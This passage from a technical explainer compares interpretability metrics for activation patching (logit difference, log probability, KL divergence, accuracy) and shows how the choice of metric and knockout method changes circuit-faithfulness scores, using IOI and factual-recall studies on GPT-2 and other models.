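This equals the average of nine ordinary logit differences, one for each alternative. The softmax normaliser still cancels, and the metric still corresponds to a direction in the residual stream. But the value no longer gives the odds between two answers. A patch can raise the metric by lowering the logit of a class the model had almost no chance of choosing.

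The logit difference can also be near zero when the model isn't undecided between the classes. Kumaran and colleagues corrupted the runs by replacing the embeddings of the answer tokens with averages from other trials. The logit difference fell to nearly zero, while the model's reported confidence dropped to the lowest level. They therefore also tracked the reported confidence and how often the first output token changed. All three measures recovered substantially when they restored the activation at the line break after the answer, with the peak at layer 25.

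### Answers longer than one token

If an answer has several tokens, the first may not be enough to identify it. A model that splits numbers into digits would begin both 40 and 45 with "4", so a logit difference on the first token would always be zero. Niu, Zhu and Che (2026), in *Inside VLM Chart Reading*, avoided this problem in a study of two models that read values from bar charts. They scored the whole answer by adding the log probabilities of its tokens:

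S(answer) = log P(token 1) + log P(token 2 given token 1) + …

To calculate the later terms, they used teacher forcing, feeding the model the answer's own tokens instead of letting it generate freely. They then subtracted the score of the altered chart's answer from the score of the original chart's answer and normalised the result with the usual formula.

This method needs log probabilities because summed logits would give a different result. The normaliser cancels for the first token, since both answers follow the same prompt. Once the answers diverge, the model predicts their remaining tokens from different contexts, whose normalisers generally don't cancel. The difference in summed log probabilities is still the log odds between the two complete answers, but direct logit attribution can no longer split it exactly along one fixed direction.

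In one experiment, Niu and colleagues changed the height of a bar by one axis tick and patched the image tokens around its top. This restored an average of 0.783 of the difference in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 0.936 in InternVL3.5-8B. Patching the part of the bar that both charts shared restored 0.328 and 0.490. They did not clip values to the range from 0 to 1, and they confirmed that no denominator was smaller than one millionth. That check rules out division by almost zero but would allow a denominator of 0.01. As a stronger safeguard, they used only chart pairs that both models read correctly, so the preferred answer should reverse between the two charts.

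### Tracing a logit without a prompt pair

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), from the AI company Anthropic, describes a method that needs only one prompt. It replaces a model's MLPs with more interpretable units called features, then builds an attribution graph that traces how these features contribute to an output token. The method freezes the normalisation scale, as in direct logit attribution, and also the attention patterns, so that the direct effects between features are linear.

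The target still needs a baseline. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which applies a version of the method to Qwen-3 models, subtracts the mean unembedding vector from the token's unembedding vector, so the token is compared with the average of the entire vocabulary. The graph's targets are the smallest set of likely tokens that covers 95% of the probability, up to ten tokens. On the prompt about John, Mary and the milk, the ten most likely tokens cover just under 90%, so a graph would trace all ten, including "the" and "them".

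With such a broad baseline, processing shared by the plausible answers remains visible. Ameisen and colleagues traced how a model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". One path starts from the words "plays" and "sport" and promotes basketball, football and other sports. Another starts from "Michael Jordan", promotes "basketball" and suppresses "football". In the logit difference between "basketball" and "football", the first path would cancel to the extent that it promotes both equally. If both tokens are targets in the graph, a researcher can recover that comparison by subtracting the contributions to one from the contributions to the other, which also cancels the vocabulary average.

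## Where metrics disagree and how the logit difference misleads

A patch can change the logit of every token in the vocabulary, and a metric reduces those changes to one number. Two metrics can therefore rank the same components differently, even on the same runs.

### One shift on several scales

If the right answer and the contrast answer share all the probability, the probability of the right answer is 1 / (1 + e^−LD), where LD is the logit difference. The table shows how adding 2 to the logit difference changes this probability from four starting points.

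| Logit difference | Probability of right answer | Log probability | Top answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6 → −4 | 0.2% → 1.8% | −6.00 → −4.02 | Stays wrong |
| −1 → 1 | 26.9% → 73.1% | −1.31 → −0.31 | Becomes right |
| 0 → 2 | 50% → 88.1% | −0.69 → −0.13 | Tie becomes right |
| 4 → 6 | 98.2% → 99.8% | −0.02 → −0.002 | Stays right |

The change in probability ranges from 1.6 to 46.2 percentage points, so a component can look important by this metric just because the rest of the model was already close to a tie between the two answers.

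Log probability follows the logit difference closely while the right answer is unlikely, but it hardly changes once the model gives that answer a high probability. Heimersheim and Nanda call this saturation. Log probability also can't distinguish a component that raises the logits of both names from one that raises only the logit of "Mary", and it can go up because a competing token's logit went down.

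Accuracy and rank change only when an answer crosses a threshold. The component that pushes it across can therefore appear responsible for the whole effect, while others that contributed just as much appear to have done nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with GPT-2 medium and a prompt about the city where the Eiffel Tower stands. The rank of the right answer jumps at around layer 15 and shows no effect elsewhere. Its probability jumps at around layer 17, where the logit difference rises only modestly. They still consider accuracy a good fit for confirming a finished circuit, because the goal then is to check whether the model gets the answer right.

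The logit of the right answer doesn't saturate, but its level is arbitrary, and it responds to components that raise many logits at once. TransformerLens reduces this problem by centring the logits on zero by default.

KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence compares the model's whole output with its output in the clean run:

KL = Σ P_clean(token) × log [P_clean(token) / P_patched(token)].

KL divergence is zero when the two output distributions match and positive when they differ on any token. It can detect a patch that makes the model write "the" instead of a name, which the logit difference misses if the gap between the two names' logits doesn't change. But it also picks up changes unrelated to the task, and it doesn't show whether the patched model favours "Mary" too little or too much.

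Heimersheim and Nanda recommend using several metrics, since computing another takes little extra computation once the model has run. They trust the logit difference most when the metrics disagree.

### How the metric changed the findings

Zhang and Nanda measured how much the choice of metric matters in a factual recall experiment on GPT-2 XL. They patched MLPs at every token position and compared the total effect at the last subject token with the total at the middle subject tokens.

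| Corruption | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Token replacement | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Gaussian noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

Meng and colleagues used noise as the corruption and probability as the metric when they concluded that the last subject token was decisive. With the same noise but the logit difference as the metric, the middle tokens had the larger total effect.

The exponential scale of probability probably explains part of this. When an answer is unlikely, adding 1 to its logit multiplies its probability by about 2.7, and adding 3 multiplies it by about 20. The second effect is three times as large in logits, but the gain in probability is about 11 times as large. The strongest positions therefore stand out more when effects are measured in probability, but that doesn't mean the model's computation is equally concentrated there.

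Probability can also miss harmful components, because it cannot fall below zero. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted IOI sentences by replacing S2 with the other name, the average probability of the original answer fell to 0.03. No patch could then lower it by more than 0.03. Their cutoff for detecting a harmful head was two standard deviations below the mean effect, or −0.027, so a head had to remove almost all the remaining probability to be detected. Negative head 11.10 scored −0.022 and was missed, although the logit difference and KL divergence both detected it.

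With ABC prompts, the probability of the original answer was only 0.0005, which left it almost no room to fall, and the probability metric detected neither negative head. The logit difference again detected both. Noising would avoid this problem because it starts from the clean run, where the probability of the right answer is about 49% and can move in either direction.

### When damage looks like recovery

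The main objection to the logit difference is that it also rises when a patch only lowers the contrast answer's logit. In the corrupted run, the model gives "John" a much higher logit than the other name, so almost any disruption can narrow the gap.

If a patch erases all preference between the names, the logit difference is 0. This is halfway between the corrupted run's −3.55 and the clean run's 3.55, so the normalised effect is 0.5. In the extreme case, a patch could get this score by making the model give all of its roughly 50,000 tokens the same probability. The probability of "Mary" would fall from about 3% to 0.002%, but measured by the logit difference, the patch would appear to have restored half the behaviour.

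Less severe damage is harder to recognise. The table gives invented logits for a model with only three plausible next tokens. The first patch transfers half the difference between the runs, while the second stops the model from promoting "John" but leaves the logit for "Mary" unchanged.

| Run | "Mary" | "John" | "the" | Normalised effect | P("Mary") |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 17.55 | 14.00 | 15.00 | 1 | 90% |
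| Corrupted | 14.00 | 17.55 | 15.00 | 0 | 3% |
| Half the signal restored | 15.78 | 15.78 | 15.00 | 0.5 | 41% |
| "John" suppressed | 14.00 | 14.00 | 15.00 | 0.5 | 21% |

The individual logits show whether patching raised "Mary" or only lowered "John". In the last row, the logit for "Mary" has not changed, and "the" is now the top answer. Probability doesn't separate the two cases, because "Mary" gains some of the probability that "John" loses. A third token's logit is a useful reference point, since the overall level of the logits is arbitrary.

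Patching in both directions also helps, but only for large effects. An activation that carries the whole distinction between the prompts scores 1 in denoising and 0 in noising. A patch that only erases the preference scores 0.5 in both, but so does a component that carries exactly half the distinction. A better control is to patch in an activation from another prompt with the same answer as the corrupted one. This should change the score little if the component only carries the answer, but the score will still rise if overwriting the component causes damage.

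### Three metrics in both directions

Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues combined several of these checks in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026). They asked Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, an open-weight model, whether goals were short-term or long-term. One prompt might describe cooking a warm dinner for the family, while its partner might describe becoming a top chef in the city. They patched 160 pairs twice, first with "short" as the clean answer and then with "long". Each time they measured the logit difference and the log probability of each answer.

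Patching the residual stream at the final token recovered under 10% of the logit difference at layer 20 and roughly 80% at layer 27, in both directions. But by layer 24, the wrong answer's log probability had completed 47% of its fall when "short" was right, and only 23% when "long" was right. The gap between the two directions in the logit difference was just 0.06 at that layer.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also concluded that attention mainly promotes the right answer and does little to suppress the wrong one. At the most important attention layers, the right answer's log probability usually moved at least four times as much as the wrong answer's. But softmax alone could produce this pattern. The average logit difference in the corrupted runs was about −12. If a patch raises it to −6, the right answer's log probability rises from about −12 to −6, while the wrong answer's stays close to 0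 because it still has almost all the probability. Both log probabilities change in the same way whether the patch raises the right answer's logit by 6 or lowers the wrong answer's by 6.

The strongest single attention layer recovered only 0.31 of the logit difference on average, which is usually too little to reverse the model's preference, so the log probabilities can't show whether attention promotes or suppresses. Raw logits would be more informative, which is why Rios-Sialer and colleagues used them in a separate experiment on the model's preferences.

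They also measured the entropy of the model's output on one prompt pair, about a choice between two investments. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives the effective number of tokens the model is choosing among. This number was close to 1 before the patch took effect, rose to about 4 at layers 22 and 23, where recovery was about half, and fell again as recovery became complete. It could not exceed 2 if the model were choosing between only two answers, so the half-recovered model was also giving substantial probability to other tokens.

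### Preferring the right name without predicting it

A model can give the correct name a higher logit than the incorrect one and still output neither. The 99.3% success rate that Wang and colleagues reported for GPT-2 small on IOI measures only how often the correct name had the higher logit.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, measured 79.7% accuracy for the same model. They counted a success only if the first word it generated was exactly the indirect object's name. This test is stricter, but the prompts also differed, so the strictness alone may not explain the whole gap.

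The 300 sentences used eight objects, and most of the errors came from sentences about one of them. The model failed on 42 of the 45 sentences about "the keys" but on only 7.5% of the rest. Across five random samples of sentences, overall accuracy ranged from 79.7% to 85.7%, and the failure rate for "the keys" never fell below 75%. One possible reason is that "gave the keys to" often continues with "the", as in "the keys to the car". The model could then fail this test while ranking the right name well above the wrong one.

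The study also shows the weakness of accuracy as a patching metric. Moghadasi and Ghaderi found a feature labelled "cryptographic keys" that was active almost only on the sentences about keys. Removing it changed accuracy on those sentences from 6.7% to 4.4%, or from three correct answers to two. They concluded that the feature was not enough to explain the failures at that layer. The result rules out a large effect, but accuracy would have been much the same if removing the feature had closed half the logit gap between the right name and the word the model chose.

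### Scoring a whole circuit

Researchers measure a circuit's faithfulness by knocking out everything outside it and comparing its performance with the full model's. The IOI circuit's average logit difference was 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, so the circuit recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference.

Wang and colleagues also tested a naive circuit that left out the negative and backup heads. Its gap was only 0.1, so by this measure it was closer to the full model, even though it lacked components the model uses.

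Omitting negative heads from a circuit raises the logit difference, which can offset the loss from missing helpful heads. Suppose a model's helpful heads add 6 to the logit difference and its negative heads subtract 2.4, giving 3.6. A circuit with 60% of the helpful contribution and no negative heads also scores 3.6. Heimersheim and Nanda consider this an unsolved problem. KL divergence penalises deviations in both directions, but it also counts differences unrelated to the task.

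Backup heads are easy to miss because removing them has little effect while the main heads work. They also make the main heads look less important, which is why removing the name movers lowers the logit difference by only 5%. Heimersheim and Nanda cite other research in which backups replaced about 70% of a lost contribution, so about 30% of the effect was usually still visible.

Wang and colleagues therefore added a test of completeness. They knocked out the same heads in both the circuit and the full model, then checked whether the two performed alike. The naive circuit failed when they removed random sets or whole classes of heads, because it lacked the full model's backups. Their own circuit passed those tests, but when they searched for the most damaging sets, they found some that opened a gap of 3.09 between the circuit and the full model, or 87% of the original logit difference. The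 naive circuit did about as badly in this search.

A circuit can also score high without closely matching the model. The IOI circuit outperformed the full model on the sentences in which Nainani and colleagues repeated Mary's name, so it is a poor description of what the model does on them.

### How the test changes the score

The 87% figure also depends on how Wang and colleagues knocked out the rest of the model. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) tested the same circuit in different ways.

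- **Nodes or edges.** Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections, or edges, but tested it by replacing the outputs of whole heads, or nodes. Replacing only the connections outside the circuit gave substantially higher scores. At the circuit's specified token positions, the median was well over 100%.
- **Replacement values.** Activations from individual ABC prompts gave lower scores than averages over many of them. The difference was statistically significant for nodes but not for edges.
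- **Size of the ABC set.** Wang and colleagues averaged over about seven examples per template. Scores rose steadily as Miller and colleagues enlarged the set.
- **Token positions.** Scores fell when they knocked out components at every position, instead of leaving the circuit's own positions intact.
- **Name order.** The circuit scored higher on sentences that named the subject first than on those that named the indirect object first.

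Some combinations gave scores above 100% or below 0%. Miller and colleagues consider the high edge-based score especially worrying because that test best matches the circuit Wang and colleagues proposed.

The order of averaging also affects the score. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences first and then took the ratio, while averaging a separate percentage for each prompt gave substantially higher scores. For example, suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3.2 and 0.5. The ratio of the averages is 90%, but the individual ratios are 80% and 500%, which average 290%.

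Miller and colleagues found individual scores in the tens of thousands of percent, and the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points. Taking the ratio of averages avoids these extremes, but it hides how much the circuit's performance varies. The circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual sentences.

Knocking out a component can remove information or insert contrary information. Miller and colleagues showed this with a model that recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. When they replaced all its activations with averages, it was right about a third of the time, as expected from guessing. When they instead used activations from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, accuracy fell to 0% because those activations supplied a wrong answer.

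They then studied tiny transformers compiled from known programs, where researchers can check a proposed circuit against the program itself. One of these models calculates the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. One of its connections carries only each token's position, which is the same for every input. This connection counts as part of the circuit if researchers replace its activation with zeros, which destroys the position information, but not if they replace it with the activation from another input, which changes nothing.

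Earlier research judged three automatic circuit-finding methods against the circuit defined by setting activations to zero, and none fully recovered it. Miller and colleagues adapted the methods to test individual connections and judged them against the circuit defined by replacing activations with those from other inputs. All three methods recovered that circuit perfectly.
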